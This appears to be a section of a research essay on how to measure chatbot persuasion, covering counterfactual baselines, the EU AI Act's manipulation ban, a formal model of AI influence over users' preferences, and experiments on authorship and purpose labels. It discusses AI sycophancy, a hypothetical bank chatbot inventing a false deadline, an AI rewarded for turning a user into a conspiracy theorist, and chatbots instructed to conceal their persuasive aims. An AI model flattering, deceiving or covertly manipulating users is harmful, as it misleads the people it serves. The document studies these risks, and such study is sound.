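Tappin argues that a chatbot has no fixed effect, because an effect is always a difference from something else. The same is true of a drug, which can look helpful against a placebo and useless or harmful against the treatment patients would otherwise have had. Tappin accepts that different alternatives suit different purposes, but someone who wants to know what chatbots do to individuals or society should compare them with whatever people would otherwise have been doing.

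One of Tappin's examples is Therabot, a chatbot that experts tuned to treat mental illness. In a randomized trial, people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more over four weeks with Therabot than people on a waiting list did. There is some evidence that waiting lists make symptoms worse, perhaps because it is stressful to know that help exists and you can't have it yet. The university's press release suggested that Therabot rivalled human therapy, but the trial didn't compare the two. A waiting list can still be the right comparison, because therapists are scarce and some patients would otherwise have had to wait.

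Another example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. A study in *Science* found that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The humans were mostly anonymous Reddit users and advice columnists, who have little reason to spare anyone's feelings. In the same study, people who discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right than people who used a non-sycophantic one. But in one experiment, the researchers had told the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's conduct as morally unacceptable. Most people would otherwise discuss a quarrel with a spouse or a friend, and Tappin suspects that friends may flatter us even more than chatbots do.

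That is only a suspicion, and a reversed sign in the Therabot case is also hypothetical. Tappin's better evidence comes from studies of factual knowledge. People who used ChatGPT to look into US crime rates and vaccine safety ended up with more accurate views than people who looked nothing up, and researchers couldn't detect a difference in accuracy between them and people who searched the internet. But other researchers found that chatbot users sometimes ended up with less accurate beliefs than people given material written by scientific bodies. Most of these studies used versions of ChatGPT that are now well out of date, so they illustrate the principle better than they describe current systems.

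Research on persuasion, including work by Tappin, has so far measured the size of effects. Recent chatbots have a consistently large effect compared with no message and a smaller one compared with static text, such as an email. It is unclear whether they have any reliable advantage over video advertisements.

A campaign that switches to a persuader far more effective in conversation can still change fewer minds if too few people start a conversation. Tappin points out that far fewer people may be willing to discuss politics with a chatbot for ten minutes than to sit through a 30-second video. Suppose the campaign in the invented example replaces its canvassers and advertisements with the chatbot. If 5% of people agree to chat, the average shift across everybody is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 points, less than the 0.85 points from the canvassers and advertisements. The chatbot does better only if more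 than about 7% agree.

Tappin also applies the comparison to honesty. Chatbots that try to persuade people often get facts wrong, but political advertisements are also full of spin and selective quotation. Replacing a misleading advertisement with a somewhat less misleading chatbot might leave voters better informed overall, though anyone the chatbot misled would still have reason to complain.

### Finding out what chatbots displace

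To work out the real mix of alternatives, researchers need to know what people would do if they weren't talking to chatbots, and there is little evidence on this. Records of online behaviour show, for example, that people click through to fewer websites when a search engine gives them an AI summary, but they can't capture offline alternatives such as phoning a sister. Researchers can ask about those in surveys, though people are poor at remembering how they spent their time and at predicting what they would do instead.

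The alternatives also change as chatbots spread. Tappin imagines that the friend you would once have called is now busy with a chatbot too. The views this friend shares over dinner might also have come from a chatbot, so it is hard to say what the purely human alternative would have been.

Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, where the same problem arose earlier. Researchers could pay randomly chosen users to give up chatbots for a few weeks and see what they do with the time. They could also ask people to keep diaries, send brief questions to their phones during the day, or follow the same people for years as their habits change. The abstinence experiment is probably the most informative because it creates the alternative instead of asking people to imagine it. But because everybody else would still have a chatbot, it wouldn't show what a society without chatbots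 would be like.

Research on value shifts would need more detail than a time diary provides. An entry reading "talked to my sister about the funeral" doesn't show which view the sister favored or how strongly she argued for it. Researchers would have to record the content of these conversations, or measure people's values before and after the period without chatbots.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

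European law already includes a question of this kind. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems if, among other things, they cause people to take a decision that they "would not have otherwise taken". In the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the Commission divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

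1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

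There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. The ban does not require intent, so it can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, unless the manipulation is merely incidental and the provider took suitable precautions.

The second condition means a large effect isn't enough. The ban doesn't cover an AI that changes a million minds with accurate information and open aims, even if none of those minds would otherwise have changed. The fourth condition also leaves much covert influence outside the ban. For example, the Commission says the ban doesn't cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting isn't significant harm. A smoker who never agreed to subliminal treatment might still object, so influence that the ban permits isn't always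 legitimate. The ban also concerns decisions and behaviour. The Commission mentions effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, but a chatbot that only softened someone's view of favouritism would be unlikely to meet the third and fourth conditions.

Tappin found no statement in the Act or the guidelines of what "otherwise" refers to. Passing phrases in the guidelines imply three different baselines. When explaining manipulative techniques, the European Commission refers to decisions people would not normally have made without those techniques. When explaining deception, it refers to behaviour that would not have happened without exposure to the AI system or its content. When distinguishing manipulation from persuasion, it refers to what people might have decided if they had been fully aware of the influences on them.

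We can reach different verdicts on the same case depending on which human alternative we compare against. Suppose a bank's chatbot invents a deadline, and a customer hurries to put her savings into a risky fund and loses them.

| What "otherwise" means | What she would have done | Did the chatbot change her decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The same chatbot, without the false deadline | Bought the fund the next day | No, except for the timing |
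| No chatbot | Left the money in her savings account | Yes |
| The same chatbot, but she knows the deadline is false | Lost trust in the bank and refused | Yes |

None of the three baselines refers to a human persuader. The bank might argue that its sales staff use the same false deadline just as successfully. That could matter if "otherwise" means having no chatbot, since the customer might then have phoned a branch, but it is irrelevant under the other two readings. The argument also would not clear the bank of liability, because EU consumer law separately prohibits misleading sales practices, whether by a human or an AI.

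The gap may cause less trouble in practice than Tappin fears. The Commission draws on consumer law, under which an authority doesn't have to prove that a practice changed any particular customer's behaviour. The authority asks whether the practice was likely to impair the decisions of an "average" person in the targeted group, though it can consider specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalized. It still has to decide which part of the situation to imagine removing, and reasonable officials could disagree about that.

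A court could settle the matter. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But no decision under Article 5(1)(a) was known by early December 2026. The ban has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Member states told the Commission that they lacked concrete cases to judge the prohibitions by, and many were slow to set up the necessary authorities. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list included national contact points for only eight of the 27 countries.

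Enforcement has since begun, though apparently not on the question of what people would otherwise have decided. Denmark's digital agency announced in September that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, and telemarketing was among the industries it visited (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). An inspection can end without a ruling on that question. The dispute in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concerns incidents at AI companies, not manipulation.

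### Baselines in formal models

Computer scientists meet the same difficulty when they try to specify mathematically what an AI should aim for. They usually give the AI a fixed reward function, which scores each outcome by what a person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead let the person's wants change, partly in response to the AI, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write θ for the person's "cognitive state", meaning everything that affects how the person evaluates things, and each θ has its own reward function.

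They note that one can't call a change "influence" without asking what it is relative to. Their answer is an *inaction policy*, π_noop, under which the AI always does nothing. Let ξ^θ be the sequence of cognitive states that a person passes through. An AI following policy π influences the person if

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop),

that is, if it changes the probabilities of those sequences. Carroll and colleagues call the right-hand side the "natural" evolution of the person's reward function. It needn't be free of influence, because friends and advertisers carry on as usual while the AI does nothing. It therefore corresponds to what would in fact have happened without the AI, and not to what happens when nobody influences the person.

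Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. For a chatbot, it could mean staying silent, refusing to discuss the topic or giving a neutral summary, and these could affect the user differently. They recommend more caution about influence wherever inaction is especially hard to define.

Even with a clear baseline, somebody has to decide which version of the person should judge the result. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original self scores the first step at −100, but the converted Bob scores each further dose of conspiracy content at +100. If the AI maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, converting him pays off from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each:

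| Objective | What the AI aims for | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfy the person's wants at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | Satisfy the wants the person ends up with | Any manipulation is fine if the person approves afterwards |
| Initial reward | Satisfy the wants the person started with | It can lock in old views, or leave the person miserable |
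| Natural shifts reward | Satisfy the wants the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those wants, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Satisfy current wants without altering how they would have evolved | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Satisfy the person at the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the AI can't plan |
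| Privileged reward | Satisfy one set of wants that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Act only if every possible self likes the result at least as much as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Using a person's original or "natural" wants as the standard does not always stop an AI from changing them. Carroll and colleagues give a counterexample, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy, and he will never act on this ambition without encouragement. An AI that serves his original wants will push him into poetry, and he will come to hate being a poet. An AI that serves his natural wants will do the same, because without the AI he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

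ParetoUD avoids this by giving every possible self a veto. It permits a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as the person in state θ would score it. From the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy can improve on for some selves without making it worse for others. As a standard for value shifts, this seems much too cautious. Someone who abandons a cruel prejudice has a possible self, the prejudiced one, who would have vetoed the conversation that changed their mind.

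None of the eight objectives uses a human persuader as the baseline, but adding one is easy. If π_human describes how a particular human would have acted, the test becomes P(ξ^θ | π_AI) = P(ξ^θ | π_human). This is much stricter than testing for equal average shifts, as experimenters do, because it requires the AI and the human to lead people through the same changes, in the same order and with the same probabilities.

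Even passing that test wouldn't settle whether the influence was legitimate. Carroll and colleagues observe that the influence in Bob's example may seem desirable if the story changes but all the numbers stay the same. For example, Bob might hate the idea of physiotherapy at first and later value it as much as the original Bob values his conspiracy theories. A human who matched the AI in one story would also match it in the other.

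## Experiments that change only the stated author

A label-swap experiment uses the simplest human alternative, an imagined person who says exactly what the AI said. Four recent experiments estimated the label effect, L, this way and got inconsistent results.

### One message, three labels

Gallegos and colleagues used short written messages, which make the cleanest test. They chose four policy questions that people don't discuss much, so that opinions would be easier to change. In June 2024 they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a message of about 100 words on each question. The messages argued that geoengineering is too risky, that importing drugs endangers patients, that colleges should pay athletes salaries, and that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. Each message cited two pieces of evidence and quoted an expert, and the researchers corrected the factual errors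 by hand.

Each participant read one message. The AI-label group was told that it came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", and the human-label group was told that it came from "a policy expert trained in U.S. policy". For the third group, the message was described only as "information". Participants also picked one of ten numbered models, experts or messages, but everyone reading about the same policy saw the same text whatever they picked.

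Most people accepted the label (94.6% in the AI group and 89.3% in the human group). But Gallegos and colleagues used a lenient check that also passed anyone who had not wondered about the author until the survey asked, so some of the 89.3% may have guessed "AI" once they thought about it. In the group without a label, 39% thought the author was human, 31% thought it was an AI, and the rest were unsure.

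Agreement with the messages rose by 9.44 points under the AI label, 10.73 under the human label and 9.35 with no label. After adjusting for the policy and people's starting views, the label effect is the −1.04 points mentioned earlier, and its interval is consistent with a loss of up to about 30% of the persuasive effect. That share could be a little higher, because the experiment had no control group and some of the average shift of 9.74 points may come from answering the same question twice.

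The researchers planned their sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, so they could easily have missed a smaller penalty. With a standard error of 0.94, a true one-point loss would have produced a significant result less than one time in five. When they excluded the 86 people who failed the label check, the estimate grew to −1.82 points, with an interval from −3.74 to +0.10, which only just includes zero.

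Among the older half of participants, the AI label reduced persuasion by 3.13 points relative to the human label (interval −5.80 to −0.46). Among the younger half, it increased persuasion by a nonsignificant 1.14 points. The evidence for an age difference is weaker than these subgroup results suggest. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the older group's p-value (0.044 after correction) only for testing two age groups, although they also examined party, education, prior knowledge and experience with AI. When they tested directly whether the label effect changes with age, the p-value was 0.073. A penalty among older readers is plausible but needs to be replicated in a new sample.

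Gallegos and colleagues prefer to compare the AI label with no label when informing lawmakers, since a labelling law would leave human writing unmarked. That difference was only 0.11 points (−1.73 to +1.96). Comparing the AI label with the human label is a better test of whether readers are prejudiced, because the unlabelled group mixed readers who assumed a human author with readers who assumed an AI.

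### Three experiments with live conversations

In a conversation, a chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons, but the person also has more time to wonder who is writing. Boissin and colleagues asked 955 people to describe either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers introduced it as either an AI or an "expert", and separately varied whether its tone was neutral or human-like. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.

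A Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data, supported this null result. It favoured a model that ignored label and tone by more than 518,000 to one. But the other model had six extra terms (label, tone and four interactions), so that figure reflects the evidence against all six together. If each contributed equally, the evidence against a label effect alone would be about nine to one (the sixth root of 518,000), which is decent but far from conclusive.

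A larger problem is that only 45% of the "expert" group clearly believed their partner was human. Suppose the label makes a 6-point difference, but only to people who believe it. The average difference between the groups would then be 2.7 points if only that 45% believed it, and 4.7 points if the 34% who wrote too little to tell also did. The margin of error for the label's effect was probably around 2.4 points, judging by the margin for the comparison between the two kinds of belief, so the experiment had a fair chance of missing a 2.7-point difference.

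Boissin and colleagues found no label effect after removing the people who had detected the AI, but they caution that sorting people by something they wrote after the conversation undermines the random assignment. More people also dropped out of the "expert" group than the AI group (47.5% against 42.7%), but the null result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

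*Artificial Influence?* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) added a second human label. The study recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief and had them talk with ChatGPT for up to five rounds. Participants thought they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them. Certainty in the belief fell under all three labels, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate version of the belief.

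The expert label reduced certainty significantly more than the fellow-respondent label did, while the ChatGPT label did not. Both comparisons are with the fellow-respondent label, so they don't show that the expert label had a larger effect than the ChatGPT label. Suppose certainty falls by 5 points with the fellow-respondent label, 7 with the ChatGPT label and 8 with the expert label, and a difference must exceed 2.5 points to be significant. Only the expert label then differs significantly from the fellow-respondent label, but it differs from the ChatGPT label by just 1 point, which could easily be chance. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) summarizes the result similarly, saying that belief change increased when people believed their partner was a human expert but not when they believed it was ChatGPT. This suggests that the AI label confers no special authority, but it is weaker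 evidence that the label makes an AI less persuasive.

Ballot and colleagues found the clearest penalty. Their 554 participants, from the US and the UK, held negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Those in the two persuasion groups debated the theory for three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. The human-label group thought they were writing to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make this believable, the researchers used backstories and artificial delays, and ran the experiment only during office hours. For both groups, a second copy of the model rewrote each message in a human tone, with occasional spelling mistakes.

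Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 12.94 points under the human label, 5.88 more than under the AI label (interval 2.58 to 9.17). The gap didn't depend on which of the three humans people thought they had met. Ballot and colleagues had predicted that the AI label would be more persuasive, because they thought people would feel less judged by a machine and so have less need to defend themselves. But the AI-label group rated their partner as less neutral and as more of a threat to their freedom to decide. Under the human label, 18% of people changed their minds outright, dropping below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 12% under the AI label, but this difference was not significant.

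### Why the results disagree

Differences in the stated author's expertise could explain the mixed results, because the human labels ranged from a policy expert to a random survey respondent. Expertise may well explain the pattern within the experiment by Goel and colleagues. But it doesn't explain well why Boissin and colleagues found no advantage for an "expert" over an AI, while Ballot and colleagues found a large one for a student. Gallegos and colleagues also called their AI an "expert", which may have protected it from the penalty of a plain "written by AI" label.

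**Health topics** are the explanation Ballot and colleagues emphasize. They cite earlier research in which people trusted medical advice less when it carried an AI label, and they suggest that people pay more attention to the source when an issue affects them personally. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect. But none of the four experiments tested whether the same label reduces persuasion more on health than on other topics. Conversations about the Kennedy assassination and about vaccines, with the labels randomized within each topic, would be a much better test than comparing results across laboratories.

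**Changing opinions of AI** could also have played a part. Ballot and colleagues collected their data later than Boissin and colleagues, after more people had been disappointed by chatbots or read bad news about them. This explanation is plausible, and Gallegos and colleagues describe their own results as a picture of Americans in 2024. But the effect of changing opinions is hard to separate from the other differences between the experiments, including the model, the topic and the participants.

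Statistical power accounts for some of the disagreement, but probably not all. Gallegos and colleagues' interval includes losses of up to 2.89 points, and Ballot and colleagues' interval starts at a loss of 2.58, so a true penalty of about 2.7 points would fit inside both. But it would be near the edge of each, and the gap between the two estimates is about 2.5 times its standard error, which is more than chance would usually produce.

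**Excluding doubters** may have made the human label look more effective than it is. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people from the human-label group, roughly a third, because they doubted that they were talking to a human. That left 182. Nobody was removed from the AI-label group for this reason. If people who see through a deception are also harder to persuade, the exclusions removed such people from the human-label group but not from the AI-label group.

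The researchers checked for this by comparing the excluded people with those who stayed. They found no significant difference in age, education or initial belief, and the label effect survived an adjustment for a difference in gender. None of those measures shows how suspicious or persuadable someone is, and Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that they may have kept the most gullible participants. A rough calculation shows how much it could matter:

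| How the 87 excluded people might have changed | Average fall, human label | Lead over AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Same as those who stayed (12.94 points) | 12.94 | 5.88 |
| Same as the AI-label group (7.06 points) | 11.04 | 3.98 |
| No change | 8.75 | 1.69 |

The lead would disappear completely only if the excluded people had become about 5 points *more* confident in the conspiracy theory, which seems unlikely, but a lead of 2 to 4 points would be much easier to reconcile with the written messages. Removing doubters from Gallegos and colleagues' data moved the estimate in the same direction, from −1.04 to −1.82. The label may work only on people who believe it, or the exclusion may remove people who are hard to persuade, and we can't tell which from the data.

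Keeping participants who doubt the label in the analysis gives the effect of *attaching* it, which is what a regulator needs to know. Excluding them is an attempt to find the effect of *believing* the label, which is closer to the charge of prejudice. The effect of belief is harder to estimate because researchers can randomize which label people see but not whether they believe it.

The human label in the COVID-19 experiment came with a backstory, such as a scheme to train journalists to discuss complicated topics, and a wait for replies. Participants might judge a trainee who is practising less harshly than they would judge a human in general. Ballot and colleagues raise a similar concern. Perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the label effect, but they can't tell whether the AI seemed unusually biased or the three human roles seemed unusually neutral.

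The role of neutrality is also uncertain because participants rated it after the debate, and people who have just been persuaded may well decide that their partner was fair. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), a chatbot's stated nationality had no effect on how much it persuaded people, yet those who saw it as more objective were persuaded more in three of the four conditions. So perceived fairness and persuasion can be correlated even when the label has no effect on persuasion.

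An AI label probably reduces a persuader's effect on some audiences, usually by less than half. The evidence doesn't support the claim that labels make no difference. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in an interview for *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that source effects may still matter in other settings.

### The same chatbot but a different conversation

L is harder to interpret for a dialogue than for a written message. The label can change what a person types and therefore how the chatbot replies, so people shown different labels may be reading quite different arguments by the third round.

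People write differently to machines. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that messages people sent to AI assistants were shorter, blunter, less polite and grammatically simpler than messages between humans. Boissin and colleagues found a narrower vocabulary, but no significant difference in sentence complexity or in how people connected their arguments.

Suppose a man believes the government hid a vaccine's side effects. When a chatbot is presented as a journalist, he writes three careful sentences about a cousin who fell ill, and the chatbot explains what doctors know about that illness. When the same chatbot is presented as an AI, he types "they lied about side effects" and gets a general answer about safety monitoring. If the first conversation persuades him more, part of the label effect comes from arguments that better address his concern, not from prejudice about who made them.

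It is unclear how much this matters. *Mind the Gap* found no significant difference in how informative, explicit or emotional the messages were, the qualities a chatbot would mostly draw on when choosing its arguments. In the COVID-19 experiment, people also explained their belief before the debate started, so the chatbot had similar material for its opening argument under either label. Researchers could settle the question by recording conversations and showing the transcripts to new readers under both labels. This would again hold the wording constant, but the readers would not take part in a live exchange.

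### Varying the real author as well

Label-swap experiments have only one real author, so they can't estimate P, the persuader effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism of research on labels in general, where typically every item is human-made and only the label varies. A **crossed design** combines two real authors with two labels:

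1. Collect texts on the same task from humans and from an AI.
2. Randomly tell readers that a human or an AI wrote what they are reading, whoever actually wrote it.
3. Compare all four combinations.

Two of the four combinations carry a true label and two carry a false one.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, by Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, used this design for relationship advice. The texts came from an earlier project in which people and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had advised a friend who was facing a break-up. The researchers took the 50 human texts and 50 AI texts that earlier readers had judged most human-sounding. In the first experiment, 641 people each rated five texts from 1 to 5. One question was whether they would be satisfied with the advice. The average answers under the two explicit labels were:

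| Real author | "Human" label | "AI" label | Label difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.52 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.91 | −0.22 |
| **Author difference** | **+0.49** | **+0.39** | |

Under the human label, readers preferred GPT-4's advice by 0.49 points on the five-point scale. Telling them that an AI wrote it cost 0.22 of those points. The honest comparison, between AI advice labelled as AI and human advice labelled as human, is therefore

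−0.22 + 0.49 = +0.27,

which matches the direct calculation, 3.91 − 3.64. These are ratings instead of shifts in opinion, but the arithmetic is the same as for L + P. The author effect was slightly smaller under the AI label, but the test for an interaction was far from significant, so there is no good evidence that the two effects depend on each other.

The advantage of GPT-4's writing was clearly significant in this experiment, and the label effect was not. But the researchers excluded 288 of the original 931 participants (31%) because they couldn't recall what they had been told about the author. In a second experiment, with 500 people in the final sample, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page and added a small picture of a person or a robot. This time the label mattered. Advice labelled as human averaged 3.91 for overall quality, and advice labelled as AI averaged 3.60.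 GPT-4's texts still scored higher than the human ones, at 4.05 against 3.46.

The effect was too weak to establish in the first experiment but became significant in the second, where the researchers had made the label harder to overlook. Nothing suggests that readers in the second sample were more prejudiced. A null result from a short notice may therefore mean only that people scrolled past it without taking it in. The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had a different problem, because participants noticed the label but had already recognized the AI.

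Nobody in the relationship study had to change their mind, so it doesn't estimate how much human and AI advice would change people's views. Measuring that is straightforward with written messages. In live conversation, the combination in which a human poses as an AI is awkward, because humans type much more slowly. Contests that hide the source avoid false labels but can't measure the effect of labels.

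### Why ratings don't measure persuasion

Much of the older evidence for a penalty against AI comes from ratings. Gallegos and colleagues mention studies of news, public health messages and social media in which people preferred content they thought a human had produced. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes similar findings for paintings and poems, even though people could barely tell the AI works from the human ones. These studies are a reasonable guide to what people say they like. They also led researchers to expect that an AI label would weaken persuasion, which has proved only partly true.

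Not all the early research found a penalty for AI. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis in which Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with nearly 54,000 participants. AI and human communicators did not differ in their effects on perceptions, attitudes or actual behaviour, though AI was less effective at changing people's intentions. Huang and Wang published the meta-analysis in 2023, so it provides little evidence about current chatbots.

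Ratings and persuasion can diverge because a rating measures what readers think of a message, while persuasion is the change in what they think about the issue. A voter can admire a speech that repeats what she already believes, but her views won't change. She can also dislike a blunt pamphlet and still be persuaded by a figure she remembers from it.

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) measured both how persuasive people found a chatbot and how much they changed their opinion. People rated a chatbot as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their opinion more after talking to one that disagreed, partly because people who already agree have less room to change their opinion. A researcher who collected only the ratings would therefore have picked the wrong chatbot as the stronger persuader.

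Labels can also change how people see a source without much changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), telling people that a chatbot tended to flatter its users slightly lowered their trust in it and their view of its objectivity, but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. People may sincerely believe that a label has made them more cautious and still be persuaded by the argument.

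Lower ratings for AI-labelled text are evidence that some people would rather not receive advice or arguments from an AI. This bears on legitimacy if we judge it by whether people mind, and some accounts of autonomy give weight to such preferences whether or not the label changes anybody's mind. However, the ratings are not evidence of how much the text influences people.

### Persuasive words and fair words

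When changing the stated author makes no difference, the persuasion must come from something that stayed the same, which in these experiments is mainly the words. Research that varies the words supports this. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several altered versions of a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories. Telling it to be concise cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588, with no credible loss of effect. Only the version that could not use facts was credibly less persuasive. If people change their minds because of facts, and the facts are just as good whoever presents them, that would explain why the author's identity often matters little.

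These results support the weakest form of the parity argument's first premise, that a human who produced the same words would often have had nearly the same effect. They also count against the suspicion that chatbots persuade mainly because people regard them as neutral and all-knowing, since labeling a message as AI-written did not make it more persuasive than labeling it as written by a human expert in any experiment that compared the two.

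But bad arguments can pass the same test. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, that gave people a misleading AI-written article. The article distorted their reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. A label-swap experiment finds that the source hardly matters, with L close to zero, for both the version about trickle-down economics and an honest message about college athletes, even though the article left readers worse informed and the honest message left them better informed.

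Even if factual claims are important to persuasion, they may be false. A chatbot can invent a statistic and present it in the same tone as a real one, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that these systems can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Experiments that change only the stated author can't show whether a message was fair, because that requires checking its claims and asking what the persuader left out.

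A label sometimes gives people information about the content itself. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. This makes sense because an image of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph. An AI label doesn't weaken an argument for paying college athletes in the same way if readers can check the argument's sources. A lower score under an AI label can therefore be a sensible response to the evidence when the content is an image, but closer to prejudice when it is an argument readers can check.

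A label may also matter more where people read human and AI content side by side. In an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, readers saw identical Airbnb profiles and had less trust in those labelled as AI-written only if they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Gallegos and colleagues showed each person a single message, so their result may understate a label's effect in a social media feed where only some posts are labelled.

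These results also may not extend to values. Goel uses two statements about immigration to show the difference. "Immigrants commit more crimes than U.S. citizens" is a factual claim that evidence can correct, whereas the view that there is too much immigration may rest on concerns about fairness or national identity. Earlier research suggests that people rely on AI more readily for technical questions than for emotional or moral ones. If so, someone might accept crime figures from a chatbot but refuse to listen to it about what a country owes immigrants, and L could be near zero for the first conversation and strongly negative for the second.

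Even the best-controlled result doesn't show whether the message was fair. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the text about drug imports warned of counterfeit medicines and weak quality control. The researchers had checked its facts, but it didn't mention that imports might make medicines cheaper. That omission was the same whether the text was labeled as written by an AI or by a human policy expert.

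## Experiments that disclose purpose, political slant or sponsorship

An "AI" or "human" label leaves out facts a listener might care about, such as what the persuader wants, which political side it favours and who is paying for it. In three experiments published in 2026, researchers told people such facts about a chatbot. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions made it much less persuasive, a warning of political bias made it somewhat less persuasive, and a "Sponsored" label had little effect.

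### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

The equivalence test mentioned earlier comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, which compared three groups of about 500 British adults. Each participant discussed one of 60 policies with the same chatbot for two to six rounds. The researchers told the chatbot to act as a canvasser, to lead with little-known facts and research findings, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. They chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive, so that a disclosure would have a sizeable effect to reduce.

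One group saw no label. A second group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then a banner throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card with the position the chatbot would argue for, the text of its main instructions, and a statement that the chatbot was instructed not to mention its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the fuller disclosure. Compared with the AI label alone, the extra information reduced the shift by 6.83 points (interval 4.40 to 9.26). About a fifth of the people given the fuller disclosure couldn't correctly recall it afterwards, and an exploratory analysis estimated a reduction of about 8.6 points among those who took it in. The experiment had no active control, so 6.3 points may overstate the persuasion that remained.

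Almost everyone in all three groups recognized the chatbot, so the AI label added very little information. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing an AI label. Inattention doesn't explain the null result, because 97.8% of the second group recalled their label correctly.

The disclosure of purpose also changed what people thought of the conversation and the campaign behind it. These are the model's estimates, on scales from 1 to 7, for someone who started at 50 on the attitude scale:

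| | No label | AI label | AI label, purpose and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot tried to manipulate me | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| I argued against it in my head | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| The campaign's approach is acceptable | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 |
| The campaign deserves a penalty | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.81 |

The "penalty" here is a loss of trust and support and a call for public accountability. All four differences between the last two columns are statistically significant. Even so, people who had read the instructions leaned slightly towards finding the approach acceptable, and on average they didn't agree that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them. Their anger didn't rise significantly. Their main response was to argue back, and 15.5% wrote an explicit disagreement in the chat, compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the AI label.

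### Warnings that a chatbot favours the other party

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. Each participant held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence or deceiving anyone.

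Before the chat, one group saw a blank screen and another read a general caution that AI systems can be biased. Two other groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed (left for Republicans, right for Democrats). One of these two groups read a stronger version, which added facts about Sam Altman, who heads the company that makes ChatGPT, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

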